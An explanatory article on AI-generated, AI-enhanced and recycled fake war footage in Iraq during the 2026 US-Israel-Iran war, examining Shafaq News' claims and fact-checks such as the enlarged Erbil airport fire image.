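# AI-fabricated strike footage in Iraq during the 2026 US-Israel-Iran war

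## The war in Iraq and the kinds of false footage

During the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, AI-generated videos and pictures of drone strikes, missile interceptions and fires spread widely on Iraqi social media, the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News reported on 23 March. Real drones and missiles were hitting Iraq in the same weeks. Armed groups were attacking the airports in Erbil and Baghdad that month, so footage of either airport burning was plausible to people there. Fact-checkers have publicly examined only a few of the Iraqi clips, and much of what people believe about the spread of fake footage is still based on unverified claims.

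### How the war reached Iraq

The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026 with hundreds of air strikes on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at neighbouring countries that host American forces. Iraq hosts American forces and also has armed groups that side with Iran.

Most of these groups belong to the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), a coalition of mostly Shia armed groups that the Iraqi state officially recognises. Kataib Hezbollah is among the most powerful of the Iran-aligned members. Such groups usually claim attacks on American targets under a shared name, the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, which can obscure which faction fired. Two smaller militias, Saraya Awliya al-Dam and Ashab al-Kahf, also issue their own claims. The overlap between militias and state forces is awkward for Baghdad because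 an American strike on a militia that has just fired at the US embassy can also be a strike on a force of the Iraqi state.

Iran and the militias aimed mainly at US sites. In Baghdad, they targeted the embassy in the Green Zone, the fortified government district, and a diplomatic logistics centre beside the international airport. In Erbil, the capital of the autonomous Kurdistan Region, they targeted the US consulate and the airport, where US-led coalition troops operate. Iran also struck Iranian Kurdish opposition groups with bases in the Region.

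Other strikes hit the PMF. According to Shafaq News' *Drone incidents reported across 14 Iraqi provinces in latest escalation* (2026), some Iraqi security sources suspected the United States or Israel of the early ones, but neither country confirmed it. The United States later struck the PMF openly, and Saudi Arabia joined the strikes in July.

The federal government tried to stay out of the war but never fully succeeded. Under Prime Minister Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, it said that nobody was allowed to use Iraq as a base for strikes across its borders. It also condemned the strikes on the PMF and authorised all its forces, including the PMF, to respond in self-defence. Ali al-Zaidi, who succeeded al-Sudani in May, carried a US-Iran ceasefire proposal to Tehran. Iranian officials objected that it did not settle who controls the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran rejects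 Iraqi-led US ceasefire deal*.

The Kurdistan Regional Government (KRG), which runs the autonomous Region from Erbil, took the same position. Its prime minister, Masrour Barzani, told Al Jazeera in August, "We do not want to be a part of any conflict" (van Wilgenburg, 2026, *Coalition Forces Intercept Three Explosive Drones Over Erbil*).

Much of the official information about attacks comes from two bodies. US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American military operations in the Middle East and gives the official US account of them. The Kurdistan Region's Counter-Terrorism Directorate announces drone attacks and interceptions over Erbil. Iraq's Communications and Media Commission (CMC), a federal body, regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.

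### The war in Iraq by date

- 28 February: Iran fires missiles and drones at Erbil's airport and the US consulate there, and air defences stop most of them. The same day, strikes on Jurf al-Sakhar, a town south of Baghdad, kill two PMF fighters.
- 10 March: Six drones fly at the US logistics centre near Baghdad's airport. Defenders bring down five, and the sixth lands near a guard tower.
- 14 March: A missile hits the helipad of the US embassy in Baghdad. Four days later a drone hits the embassy.
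- 21 March: A militia drone starts a fire at Victory Base, a US compound by Baghdad's airport that also appears in the armed groups' own attack videos. Rockets and drones target the logistics centre again the next day.
- 23 March: A US air strike on a PMF base at Habbaniyah, in Anbar province west of Baghdad, kills 15 fighters, one of them a commander. Two days later a strike on a military clinic at the base kills seven people.
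- 8 April: The United States and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire. Washington extends it indefinitely on 21 April.
- 8 July: The ceasefire collapses after Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.
- 29 July: American and Saudi forces strike PMF sites in seven provinces, in response to drone attacks on Saudi oil installations and US troops. The PMF reports at least 20 dead.
- 17 August: Two drones hit Barzani's office and the home of the Region's intelligence chief.
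- 8 November: A drone hits the Khor Mor gas field in the Kurdistan Region.

Drone attacks on Erbil continued after the April ceasefire. Shafaq News' *Iraqi Kurdistan downs two explosive drones over Erbil* (2026) reports that on 14 April, six days into the ceasefire, warplanes shot down two explosive drones launched from Iranian territory. The raids grew larger after the fighting resumed in July, and one evening coalition forces shot down eight drones over the city in under half an hour. Peregraf's *Iraqi PM Condemns Erbil Drone Attack* covers that raid and links to footage described as the US consulate's defences firing at incoming drones. Genuine clips of interceptions over Erbil were therefore circulating, and a forger could copy their look.

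The August attack came closer to the Region's leadership. Mahmoud (2026), in *Drone attacks target Kurdistan prime minister's office in Erbil*, reported that the local counter-terrorism service identified the aircraft as Hadid-110 drones and said they had come from Iran.

As of early December 2026, the war continues, though less intensely in Iraq than in March. The Khor Mor attack set a storage tank on fire and halted production, and the KRG's electricity ministry expected to lose 2,800 megawatts of generating capacity. Nobody had claimed the attack when DeCamp (2026) reported it that night in *Drone Hits Gas Field in Iraq's Kurdistan Region*.

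The militias still hold weapons. After meeting President Trump in July, al-Zaidi pledged to disarm them by 30 September, also the date for the last coalition forces to leave. Three weeks before the deadline, *Why is Iraq unable to disarm Iran's militia allies?* (Georgy and Rasheed, 2026) described strong resistance. By 12 November, one of the prime minister's aides was saying there would be no deadline this year, according to *No deadline for disarming militias this year, says Iraqi Prime Minister's aide* (Shehadi, 2026). Later that month, government forces began taking control of Jurf al-Sakhar from Kataib Hezbollah after negotiations and without a battle, according to *Can Iraq break the grip of Iran-backed militias* (Gornall, 2026).

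### How much real danger there was

The broadest survey of the early weeks comes from Shafaq News, which compiled security briefings, local government statements and field reports from 1 to 13 March and last updated its list on 24 March. It found drone incidents in at least 14 of Iraq's 19 provinces. "Incidents" here include confirmed strikes, drones that air defences shot down, and debris that fell on neighbourhoods afterwards, so the figure is a better measure of how widely the danger spread than of how many targets the drones hit.

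The same survey puts the PMF's losses up to that point at 27 dead and 50 wounded in 32 air strikes. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq claimed more than 200 attacks on US military facilities and said it had killed 13 Americans, which US officials did not confirm. On 12 March, the US military lost a KC-135 refuelling plane with six crew over western Iraq. The Islamic Resistance said it had hit a KC-135, but US officials denied that hostile fire caused the crash.

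Iraqi officials had published no full list of the places hit. This seems to me the most useful fact in the survey for understanding fakes, because residents who doubted a clip had no official list to check it against.

Shafaq News counted about 650 missile and drone incidents in the Kurdistan Region by 14 April, with 16 dead and 100 injured. *Three months of Iran-linked attacks on the Kurdistan Region of Iraq* (2026), by Community Peacemaker Teams, a monitoring group with staff in the Region, lists 751 attacks, 22 dead and 112 injured by early June. In August Barzani spoke of 1,000 attacks, a round number from a politician with a case to make, but broadly consistent with the two earlier counts.

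The counts imply roughly 14 incidents a day up to mid-April and about two a day over the next seven weeks. Attacks turned deadly again in July, when drones killed around nine people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran escalates drone strikes on Kurdish opposition bases in northern Iraq*. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw counted six drones and one missile in all of November, in a Kurdish-language report by حوسێن (2026), *ئەم مانگە بە شەش درۆن و مووشەکێک هێرش کراوەتە سەر هەرێمی کوردستان*. The fakes that Shafaq News described in March therefore appeared during the most dangerous period of the war for the Region.

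The war has killed at least 146 people in Iraq. More than 100 of them belonged to the PMF, and 32 died in the Kurdistan Region, most of them Kurdish fighters.

### Four kinds of false footage

People tend to call any misleading war clip "AI". In practice four different things circulate under that name:

- An AI-generated image or video comes wholly from a generative AI model, with no camera recording behind it.
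- An AI-enhanced image is a real photograph that someone has run through an AI tool to sharpen it, recolour it or add detail, which sometimes changes what it shows.
- Recycled footage is genuine footage of another time or place that someone presents as a current event.
- Video-game footage is a screen recording of a game, usually a realistic military simulator, that someone posts as film of real combat.

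The last kind, video game footage, is older than the current AI tools. In 2022 the Czech studio Bohemia Interactive complained publicly that clips from its game Arma 3 kept circulating as footage of real wars, including the war in Ukraine. Such clips tend to be dark, shaky and low in resolution, which makes the game's graphics harder to recognize.

### How a prompt or a photo becomes a strike scene

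Most video generators work by removing random visual noise. During training, engineers take a vast number of real clips with written descriptions, add noise to them, and adjust a neural network until it can recover the picture using the description as a guide. To make a new clip, a user types a prompt such as "drone hits a hangar at night, filmed on a phone". The program starts from pure noise, and the network removes it in many small steps, bringing the result closer to the prompt each time. It processes the frames together, so smoke in one frame keeps rising in the next. The network has learned how explosions tend to look in phone videos, but the software never checks whether the hangar exists.

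A user can also start from a photograph of a street in Erbil and ask the model to add a fire behind the rooftops. The model can use the photograph as the opening frame and generate the rest, producing a clip of a fake fire behind more or less real buildings.

Enhancement applies related methods to a single picture. A phone photo of a distant fire at night holds very little information, just a few orange pixels and some grey. A sharpening tool has to fill in the rest based on what fires usually look like, and it may well produce a bigger and more detailed fire than the real one. The person using the tool may not have meant to deceive anyone.

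### What the checking tools do

Reverse image search is the simplest and best tool for identifying recycled footage. A checker uploads a still from the video to Google or TinEye, which look for earlier copies online. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, gives the example of a huge explosion that X users linked to the war in Iran. It was the 2015 chemical warehouse disaster in Tianjin, China. A copy reliably dated before the claimed event proves that the footage is recycled, but finding no copy proves very little, because a newly made fake has no earlier copies.

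Geolocation means establishing where a camera stood by matching buildings, road layouts, hills or shop signs to maps and satellite images. It works well against clips that show places that don't exist, as many games and AI videos do. Tuquero notes that AI images are prone to illegible signs and invented place names. But a match does not establish the date, so old footage of Erbil airport would pass the check, and a clip generated from a photograph of a real street could pass too.

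SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put into what they create or edit. It consists of tiny changes to the image that Google's own detector can read. Anyone can check a picture for the mark by uploading it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asking. A positive result is strong evidence that the file passed through a Google tool, but it does not by itself distinguish a wholly invented scene from a real photograph that someone sharpened. A negative result does not rule out another company's generator. Some of the pictures of American soldiers in Iranian captivity that circulated in March could be identified without the detector because they still had the visible Gemini logo in the corner.

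AI detectors such as Hive Moderation are classifiers trained on large sets of real and generated files to pick up statistical differences between the two, so they do not depend on a watermark. They return a score for how likely a new file is to be AI-generated. The score is an estimate, so a detector can flag real footage as generated or miss generated footage, and the score does not show what happened at the place pictured.

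Much of the useful checking needs no special software. PolitiFact checked a video that supposedly showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking, and found that the lines on the ship did not match those in real photographs. There were also no credible reports of a sinking. Tuquero suggests asking whether footage of an event that many people should have seen exists from only one angle. In March 2026, a clip's length was another clue, because some generators, including Google's Veo, could produce no more than eight seconds at a time. Such clues go out of date quickly as generators improve.

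Suspicion of AI fakes can also lead people to call real images fake. During the same weeks, an account on X accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of huge crowds that gathered in Tehran after Iran named its new supreme leader. The crowds were real, and a photojournalist had taken the picture.

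## What Shafaq News reported on 23 March 2026

Much of the case that AI fakes flooded Iraqi social media goes back to one article, Shafaq News' *Fake war, real impact* (2026), published in English on 23 March at about 1 p.m. Baghdad time. Most of its roughly 1,000 words are about how fake footage affects people. Two residents talk about losing trust in what they see online, and four experts discuss fear, confusion and how cheap the tools have become. None of the six mentions a particular Iraqi clip. Shafaq's staff describe the fakes themselves in one sentence near the top and one paragraph in the middle, without giving a link, date, account name or platform for any of them.

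### How Shafaq News is placed to know

Shafaq News is a Baghdad agency with roots among the Feyli Kurds, a mostly Shia Kurdish minority, and it publishes in Arabic, Kurdish and English. It has better access than foreign outlets, and the contacts behind its March survey of drone incidents also tell it about strikes that few others would notice. For example, the agency's *Airstrike hits abandoned military facility in Iraq's Al-Anbar desert* (2026) cites a security source who said on 26 March that aircraft had hit a disused airfield in the Anbar desert, about 90 kilometres east of Rutba, where drones had once been built and nobody was stationed any more.

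The same contacts sometimes help Shafaq News counter rumours. After a drone killed an officer at the Baghdad headquarters of Iraq's National Intelligence Service on 21 March, social media users said Americans had been inside the building. A security source told Shafaq News that this was "completely false", according to the incident record by Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from air strikes.

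But a single unnamed source is weak evidence for a story. In June 2025 a local source told the agency about a drone crash in Erbil province. The Kurdistan Region's Counter-Terrorism Service called the story baseless the same day, according to Shafaq News' *Kurdistan Region denies drone crash in Erbil* (2025). Officials can be wrong too, so the denial doesn't settle what happened.

Knowing people in the security services helps a newsroom find out whether something exploded, but checking whether a video of an explosion is genuine takes other work, such as reverse image searches and geolocation. Shafaq's staff describe no such work in the 23 March article and name no fact-checker who did it for them.

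### What the article lists

The two passages mention twelve kinds of content. The middle column below stays close to Shafaq's wording.

| Content described | How Shafaq News said it was made | Publicly checked example from Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Captured pilot in Basra | Not stated | A related rumour of a crashed US jet |
| Drone strikes on US bases in Iraq | Fabricated | An AI image of a strike in Erbil |
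| Large fires in al-Anbar and Nineveh | Fabricated | None found |
| Missile interceptions | Fabricated | None found |
| Drone crashes | Staged | None found |
| Airstrikes | Simulated | None found |
| Explosions | AI-generated | At most, the same Erbil image |
| Military convoys | AI-generated | None found, though an old clip of a real convoy exists |
| Scenes from past conflicts | Recycled | Old clips from Baghdad |
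| Video-game scenes | Recycled | None found |
| Satellite images | Fabricated | None found |
| Ballistic missile launches | Staged | None found |

Of the twelve items, only the Basra picture has any support beyond Shafaq's word. Shafaq's staff wrote that "authorities" had debunked it but did not say which. In early March, Samant (2026) reported that the American military had denied a closely related story, that a US jet had gone down in Basra, so the picture at least belongs to a rumour that people were spreading.

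The staff attribute only two items on the list to AI: scenes of explosions and scenes of military convoys. Their opening paragraph places AI-generated material "alongside" fabricated footage of drone strikes and fires, as if the two were separate. "Fabricated", "staged" and "simulated" could each mean AI-generated video, a recording of a game, or footage of scrap metal that someone set on fire to film. The text doesn't establish that everything on the list is AI-generated, although a reader would naturally assume so because the headline is about AI.

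By 13 March, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) had covered eight AI-generated images and at least 15 videos with false captions. Their tally reflects what British users share, and it probably undercounts AI fakes, because finding an older copy of a clip is easier than proving that no camera recorded it. Still, it is another reason why someone who knew only that a clip of an Iraqi fire was false should not have assumed in March that AI had generated it.

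### "Millions of views"

Shafaq News also reported that fabricated clips had drawn millions of views within hours. It did not identify any of the clips, and it gave the figure for the "regional escalation" rather than for Iraq specifically.

Millions of views for one clip would not have been unusual in the region at the time. Noon Post's *كيف تحول الـ AI إلى جبهة دعائية موازية خلال الحرب على إيران؟* (2026), a long survey of the war's fakes published one day earlier on the Arabic-language site, cited the analytics company Cyabra for more than 110 confirmed cases with over 145 million views in two weeks, or about 1.3 million views per case. But the examples it discussed all came from outside Iraq: missiles raining on Tel Aviv, the Burj Khalifa on fire in Dubai, and the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln under attack.

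The count of 110 is also uncertain, because two sources describe it differently. Noon Post's version includes both AI fakes and recycled footage. *Disinformation and War Propaganda in the Iran-Israel-US War* (2026), a survey dated 23 March, credits The New York Times with a count of over 110 items, all of them AI-generated. Neither version gives a number for Iraq.

Two weeks later, the Sulaymaniyah branch of the Kurdistan Journalists Syndicate, a journalists' union, said "hundreds of fabricated images and videos" were circulating daily, according to Shafaq News' *Kurdistan journalists* (2026). This is the closest thing to an Iraqi figure, but it covers the whole conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States. The union is a second Iraqi source for the general complaint, though it didn't identify any clips either.

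Iraqis had encountered AI fakes before the war. In October 2025 the Digital Media Center, an Iraqi internet-monitoring organisation, warned that deepfakes were spreading quickly ahead of the country's elections (Rudaw, *AI deepfakes threaten Iraq elections, says digital media NGO*, 2025). It is therefore plausible that Iraqi users would turn the same tools on the war, but whether they did so on the scale that Shafaq's staff described is still an open question.

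### What fact-checkers found in the same categories

At least one AI fake of a strike on a US base in Iraq was circulating more than two weeks before the Shafaq article. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP published on 6 March, covered an AI image that supposedly showed a strike on an American base in Erbil.

The closest match for the "simulated airstrikes" is an AI-generated video of an attack on a US base in Qatar, which the American fact-checking site Lead Stories examined in *Video Does NOT Show Real Airstrike on U.S. Base in Qatar* (2026). The person who posted it on X announced a "100% successful strike" and in the same post asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it was real. Iran's Press TV had reported on 17 March that the Revolutionary Guard had struck Al Udeid, the big American air base in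 Qatar, so anyone sharing the video could point to an official claim. Lead Stories searched the news for a strike of that size, reasonably assuming that every major outlet would have covered one.

Clips like this were often shared in compilations. In *These videos don't show US strikes in Iran and counterattacks*, Weyand (2026) examined a compilation that supposedly showed strikes on Iranian bases and found signs of AI in three of its four clips.

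A fake missile video appeared two days after the Shafaq article. *Video of Missiles Fired From Iran Toward Israel Is AI-Generated* (2026), by the Arabic fact-checking site Misbar, covers a clip in which a journalist appears to film Iranian missiles passing overhead on their way to Israel. The claim did not concern Iraq. The invented reporter is a clever addition because viewers tend to trust footage more when someone in it seems to be doing a job.

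Several accounts also shared a clip, similar to the game footage, of an American fighter dodging Iranian missiles. *Virtual simulation PASSED OFF as ‘footage’ of conflict between US, Iran* (2026), by the Philippine fact-checkers at VERA Files, traces the clip to a YouTube channel that makes military simulations.

Military convoys are an odd item on the list, because real convoys are easy to film in Iraq and old clips of them are plentiful. In January, before the war, users shared a video of what they called a heavy new deployment of Iraqi forces along the Syrian border. Misbar's *Video Does Not Show Recent Iraqi Deployment Along the Syria Border* (2026) traced it through a reverse search to 3 December 2024, when accounts had posted it as border guards on the move. The timing of the false claim made sense, since the PMF had recently increased its presence on that border. AI convoys may well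 have circulated in March, as Shafaq's staff wrote, but anyone with access to old clips had little need to fabricate new ones.

Most of the other Iraqi clips that fact-checkers examined that month were old or unrelated. On the same day as the Shafaq article, Misbar's *Does the Video Show American Helicopters in Baghdad During Iran War?* (2026) dated a helicopter clip to April 2025. The Pakistani site Soch Fact Check found that a video said to show the storming of the US embassy in Baghdad was from 2019. A week earlier, users had shared a video of a large squadron of jets, claiming it showed Iraqis watching European Rafales and Typhoons fly back from Iran toward Israel. Thai PBS Verify's *Distorted video of Iraqis witnessing European allies’ fighter jets* (2026) reported that the footage came from an unrelated event.

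No checked Iraqi example of the fake interceptions or the staged drone crashes has surfaced. Real interceptions and crashes were common enough in Erbil that someone who saw a fake of a drone lying in a street would have had good reason to believe it. Airwars (2026) recorded that on the night of 4 March, debris from drones launched by the militia Saraya Awliya al-Dam fell on two residential areas of the city and reportedly injured a delivery driver and a child. On another occasion, Rudaw received videos of debris that had fallen on Erbil's 120-Meter Road, a busy ring road, and left a crater.

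Shafaq News staff may have watched a stream of Iraqi clips and summarised it from memory, or they may have combined a few Iraqi examples with categories familiar from coverage of the wider war. The references to Basra, al-Anbar and Nineveh fit the first explanation, since regional round-ups rarely mention those places. The satellite images, missile launches and view counts fit the second rather well, because fact-checkers had documented all of these elsewhere. The article is probably a mixture of the two, but a reader cannot tell from it which parts came from which.

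### The false satellite images

The best-known fake satellite image of the war's first weeks purportedly showed a US base in Qatar. Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted a "before vs. after" pair on X and said it showed "completely destroyed" American radar equipment. Researchers found that someone had used AI to add the damage to a Google Earth picture, from the year before, of a different US base in Bahrain. According to an AFP report in Dawn, one sign of the fabrication was a row of cars in exactly the same positions in both the authentic and altered pictures. The fake drew millions of views in several languages.

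*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) had covered the same picture on 3 March. AAP's fact-checkers traced the picture to its source image on Google Maps and found a SynthID watermark in the file.

Such pictures persuade people because viewers have learned to treat satellite images as a neutral record. Governments at war restrict what reporters can film, and for some years independent investigators have used public satellite images to get around this. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told AFP that impostor accounts were now exploiting that trust. He pointed to a second fake, which supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed only an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran. The coordinates on the image were gibberish, and AFP found a SynthID watermark in that file too.

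Brady Africk, an open-source intelligence researcher, told AFP that some of the manipulated images had the blurred details and invented features of imperfect AI, while in others someone seemed to have pasted damage onto an unaltered picture by hand. On 8 and 9 April, days after news of an Iranian attack that had injured 15 Americans, users shared an aerial view of a wrecked desert base with the caption "Latest Status of the US Base in Kuwait". Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reported that the picture matched no US base in the country and carried a SynthID watermark.

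Shafaq's staff wrote that fabricated satellite images had circulated "in several cases". No Iraqi example has come to light, and this absence is more significant than it is for phone videos because satellite images can be checked against other satellites' images of the same place. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger circulated after a militant attack, the imaging company Vantor was able to show they were fake by comparing them with its own images. A fake image of an Iraqi base could have been checked the same way. The most likely explanation is that Iraqis saw the same fake satellite images as everyone else, which showed Qatar and Bahrain.

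### The fires in al-Anbar and Nineveh

The clips of large fires are the item on the list most specific to Iraq, and the one with the least evidence behind it. Arabic searches for checks by Tech4Peace, an Iraqi fact-checking group, and by Misbar, AFP and the Lebanese newspaper An-Nahar found no fact-check of a clip from either province, and a Kurdish search found none either. The searches didn't cover statements by Iraq's Security Media Cell, which speaks for the security forces, so it may have denied particular clips.

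The closest fact-checked case from al-Anbar dates from August 2023, when TikTok users shared videos of what they called new American air strikes on the PMF near the Syrian border. One video showed a coalition strike on an Islamic State convoy at Falluja and had been posted on YouTube in June 2017, according to Lead Stories' *The US Did NOT Conduct Airstrikes Targeting Iran-Backed Paramilitary Forces In Iraq* (2023). Another showed a real American strike on the PMF in al-Anbar from about three years earlier. That second video is difficult for a fact-checker because only the date was wrong, while the province and target were right. Anyone who wanted footage of a fire in al-Anbar in March 2026 could have reused either video.

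Real strikes hit both al-Anbar and Nineveh in the weeks before the article. In al-Anbar, the Shafaq News survey for 1 to 13 March lists two PMF sites at al-Qaim on the Syrian border, armed factions' positions at Akashat and Falluja, and an army installation at al-Nukhayb, among others. In Nineveh, it lists the headquarters of two PMF brigades, in Batnaya and Bartella, and positions near al-Qayyarah. After the Akashat strike on 12 March, Asaib Ahl al-Haq, an Iran-aligned militia, spoke of "a large number of martyrs and wounded" and blamed the United States and Israel, according to 964media's *Asaib Ahl al-Haq condemns strike, accuses US and Israel*.

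The American strike on the PMF base at Habbaniyah came in the night after the article appeared, early on Tuesday 24 March by local accounts, so the false clips can't have been imitating it. Iraqis who had just read about fake fires in al-Anbar had little time before a real attack there.

Early reports about Habbaniyah also changed. That morning a PMF source told AFP that seven people had died, according to Annahar's *Seven Dead Including a Commander in Airstrike on 'Popular Mobilization Forces' Base* (2026). Within hours the PMF had named 14 fighters killed alongside its Anbar commander, Saad Dawai al-Baiji, raising the toll to at least 15, The New Region reported. The second strike, on Wednesday, also wounded 13 people, and accounts of its target differed. Annahar's *Iraq conflict escalates* (2026) ran a photograph of the smoke and described the target as a PMF base, while the Defence Ministry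 named a military clinic and a works division. A false video that appeared that morning with a toll of seven and the wrong name for the site would not have stood out for those errors.

Al-Anbar's geography also helps forgers. The province covers nearly a third of Iraq, and much of it is thinly populated desert. If a fake shows the Burj Khalifa burning, thousands of people in Dubai can see that it isn't, but far fewer people live within sight of Akashat. A fake clip of a fire on a flat horizon at night has no tower or shop sign for an AI generator to get wrong, and almost nothing for a checker to match against a map. A daylight clip showing the buildings at the Habbaniyah base would be easier to locate, because satellites have photographed them.

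## The enlarged fire at Erbil airport

On 1 March 2026, the day after Iran's first salvo, smoke rose near Erbil airport following an attack. In the best-documented Iraqi case of the war, social media users then shared a picture of the scene in which Google's AI had made the fire far larger, the column of smoke bigger and the colours stronger. Four fact-checking teams examined an AI picture of an attack on Erbil: the news agency AFP, BBC Verify, the Indian site BOOM and Australia's AAP. All four found signs of Google's AI, but they reached different conclusions about what kind of fake it was.

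### The real attack

In the first account, AFP's *Explosions, smoke near Iraq airport hosting US-led troops* (2026), one of the agency's journalists reported loud explosions early that Sunday and thick black smoke rising from the airport area. The New Region's *Pro-Iran militia attacks US military base in Erbil* (2026) described a "massive smoke plume" over the city. Rudaw counted more than ten missile and drone attacks since Saturday, mostly aimed at the airport, and reported that the coalition troops there had intercepted most of them.

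An air base that hosts US forces in Harir, a district northeast of the city, was also attacked that morning. The district's mayor told Rudaw of attacks at 4:43 and 8:15. Smoke rose there too, so someone who captioned a photograph "US base in Erbil" could honestly have meant either place.

It is unclear how much burned. Neither The New Region nor Rudaw could give a casualty figure that day. Kurdistan24's *Iraqi Militia Group Claims Drone Attack on US Bases in Erbil* reported that air defences had intercepted the drones and prevented any damage, but a photo caption in The New Arab's *Drones hit oil sites, target militants in Iraq* describes a fire breaking out at the airport on 1 March. Both accounts could be roughly right if an intercepted drone fell and started a fire, although none of these outlets offered that explanation. Fact-checkers therefore had a real fire of unknown size, which made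 the dispute over its size harder to settle.

### Four checks

Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) reported for AFP on 9 March, in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, that a dramatic picture of a blaze near the airport had a SynthID watermark but was "not a total fabrication". The original photograph shows the same scene with a much smaller fire and smoke column and duller colours. They didn't say who took the original or where AFP found it. A Pakistani newspaper ran a version of the AFP story, *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026), with an agency photograph of the real smoke, but the caption doesn't identify it as the original.

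According to Sohail's survey of the war's fakes, BBC Verify also concluded that the picture was probably based on a real image of smoke over the airport that had appeared online earlier. The BBC's journalists found a SynthID mark, an artificial-looking fireball and, on the right-hand side, oddly shaped structures that don't appear in recent photographs of the site. The structures suggest that the AI tool had redrawn more than the fire.

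BOOM published earlier, on 4 March, and had less evidence. Alphonso (2026), in *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked To US-Israel-Iran Conflict*, ran a picture from X through the detector Hive Moderation, which scored it 88.4% likely to be AI-generated. Gemini then found a SynthID mark. Alphonso concluded that the picture was AI-generated and did not mention an original.

Two days later Atkinson, at AAP, examined a picture from an Australian Facebook account. A Google Images search revealed a hidden watermark, and Atkinson wrote that the image was created with AI, again without mentioning an original.

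The four teams may not all have had the same picture. AFP's and the BBC's descriptions closely match, since both involve a real photograph of smoke at the airport, a Google watermark and an exaggerated fire. BOOM's picture showed a massive explosion with thick smoke, was on X by 1 March and had the same kind of watermark, so it was probably the same file or a close variant. AAP's picture is harder to compare with the others because Atkinson's text describes the caption and watermark but little of the scene.

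More than one version of the image may exist. Anyone could have put the same photograph through the same tool, and two runs would normally produce different fires because image generators start from random noise. Comparing the four pictures would probably show whether they differ, but AFP, BOOM and AAP did not refer to one another's checks.

If all four teams examined versions of one altered photograph, the best-known "AI-generated" picture of a strike in Iraq is an AI-enhanced photograph. None of the publicly checked pictures of strikes in Iraq from those weeks would then be wholly AI-generated.

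### Iraqi militia or Iranian drones

The people who posted the pictures credited different attackers. The X user in BOOM's check wrote that "the Iraqi resistance just lit up the US occupation base", while the Facebook user in AAP's check called it an Iranian drone strike on an ammunition depot.

Both versions matched real claims. The militia Saraya Awliya al-Dam announced that it had sent "a squadron of drones" against American bases in Erbil. That Sunday morning, Iran said it had also hit US bases in Iraqi Kurdistan, according to AFP's *New explosions heard in Iraq's Erbil* (2026). News outlets didn't settle who was responsible. The New Region linked the plume to the militia's attack, while Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick wrote of Iranian strikes. A fact-checker could therefore call the picture false but had no firm basis for rejecting either attribution. Because a column of smoke doesn't show who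 fired, supporters of the militias and of Tehran could use the same picture.

The claim that an ammunition depot was hit has much weaker support. AFP, Rudaw and The New Region did not mention a depot in their reports from 2 March. The story was also circulating as text that day, in an X post that Sharma (2026) copied onto a blog. It described drones hitting a depot near the airport, followed by secondary explosions and a fire visible across the city. The Facebook caption in AAP's check has very similar wording, "Secondary explosions and a major fire", but the writer of the X post named Saraya Awliya al-Dam as the group that claimed the attack.

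The times also do not match. The X post puts the depot strike in the evening, when AFP did report new explosions over Erbil, but the plume journalists described had risen early in the morning. If the Facebook picture was based on a photograph of the morning smoke, its caption linked that smoke to an unconfirmed evening strike.

Whether or not the caption was right about the ammunition depot, mentioning it made the picture more believable. Small drones don't usually cause enormous fires, but burning ammunition could explain the size of the flames.

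### How an enhancement tool makes a fire bigger

In a hypothetical phone photo, a distant fire fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 pixels. Enlarging the photo four times in each direction turns that square into 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400. The camera recorded at most 400 of those values, so the software has to supply at least 6,000.

Older enlargement software calculates new pixels from their neighbours, which makes the blur bigger without adding any flames. A generative tool adds detail that should look roughly like the original when shrunk back down and should also resemble the sharp pictures the model was trained on. A huge number of different patches meet the first condition, because very different flames can shrink to the same orange smudge. The second condition narrows the choice using what other fires looked like, which adds no information about the one in Erbil.

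Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that enhancement can subtly change textures, faces, lighting and backgrounds, and can make an image look more real than the original. This is a problem because people generally take sharpness as a sign of quality. Kanoulas added that the tools may "hallucinate" things that were never in the picture. For example, the enhanced photo of a US pilot in Kuwait shows four fingers on each hand.

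A less visible error can do more harm. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot a man named Alex Pretti, and an AI-enhanced frame from a video of the shooting went viral. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report that the object in his hand in the grainy original was a phone. Some people who saw the enhanced version thought it was a weapon. A few dark pixels in a hand could be either object, and a tool that sharpens them has to add detail that the original lacks.

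Sharpening alone doesn't explain the Erbil picture, though, because both the fire and the smoke column had grown. If a tool only adds fine detail, shrinking its output should give back something close to the original, with the fire covering the same part of the frame. Shrinking the Erbil picture wouldn't do that, so the tool must have been able to redraw the scene.

General-purpose image editors have that freedom. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction, and the model generates a new picture guided by both, without having to match the original pixel by pixel. An instruction to "make the fire bigger" would produce a bigger fire, but "make this clearer" might too, if most of the training pictures that resembled an attack on an airport had large fireballs. The experts who spoke to AFP warned that people trying to enhance an image can generate new content by accident. The amount of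 change here makes a deliberate request more likely, but that is only a guess without the prompt.

### Correcting a picture of a real attack

A false picture of an attack on Erbil airport had spread before. After drones attacked the airport on 11 September 2021, a photograph supposedly showing the result went viral on Facebook. Shafaq News' *Fact-checking* (2021) reported that AFP's fact-checkers had identified it as one of the agency's own pictures, taken in November 2019 during an Israeli raid on Khan Yunis in the Gaza Strip.

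The 2026 picture was much harder to check because it was based on a real scene from the right place and day. A reverse image search could turn up genuine photographs of the same smoke, which would seem to confirm the picture. Geolocation might well succeed too, if the AI tool had kept enough of the real buildings. Lead Stories had helped disprove the video of a strike in Qatar by searching for news of such a large attack, but the same search for Erbil would have found AFP and Rudaw reports of explosions and smoke.

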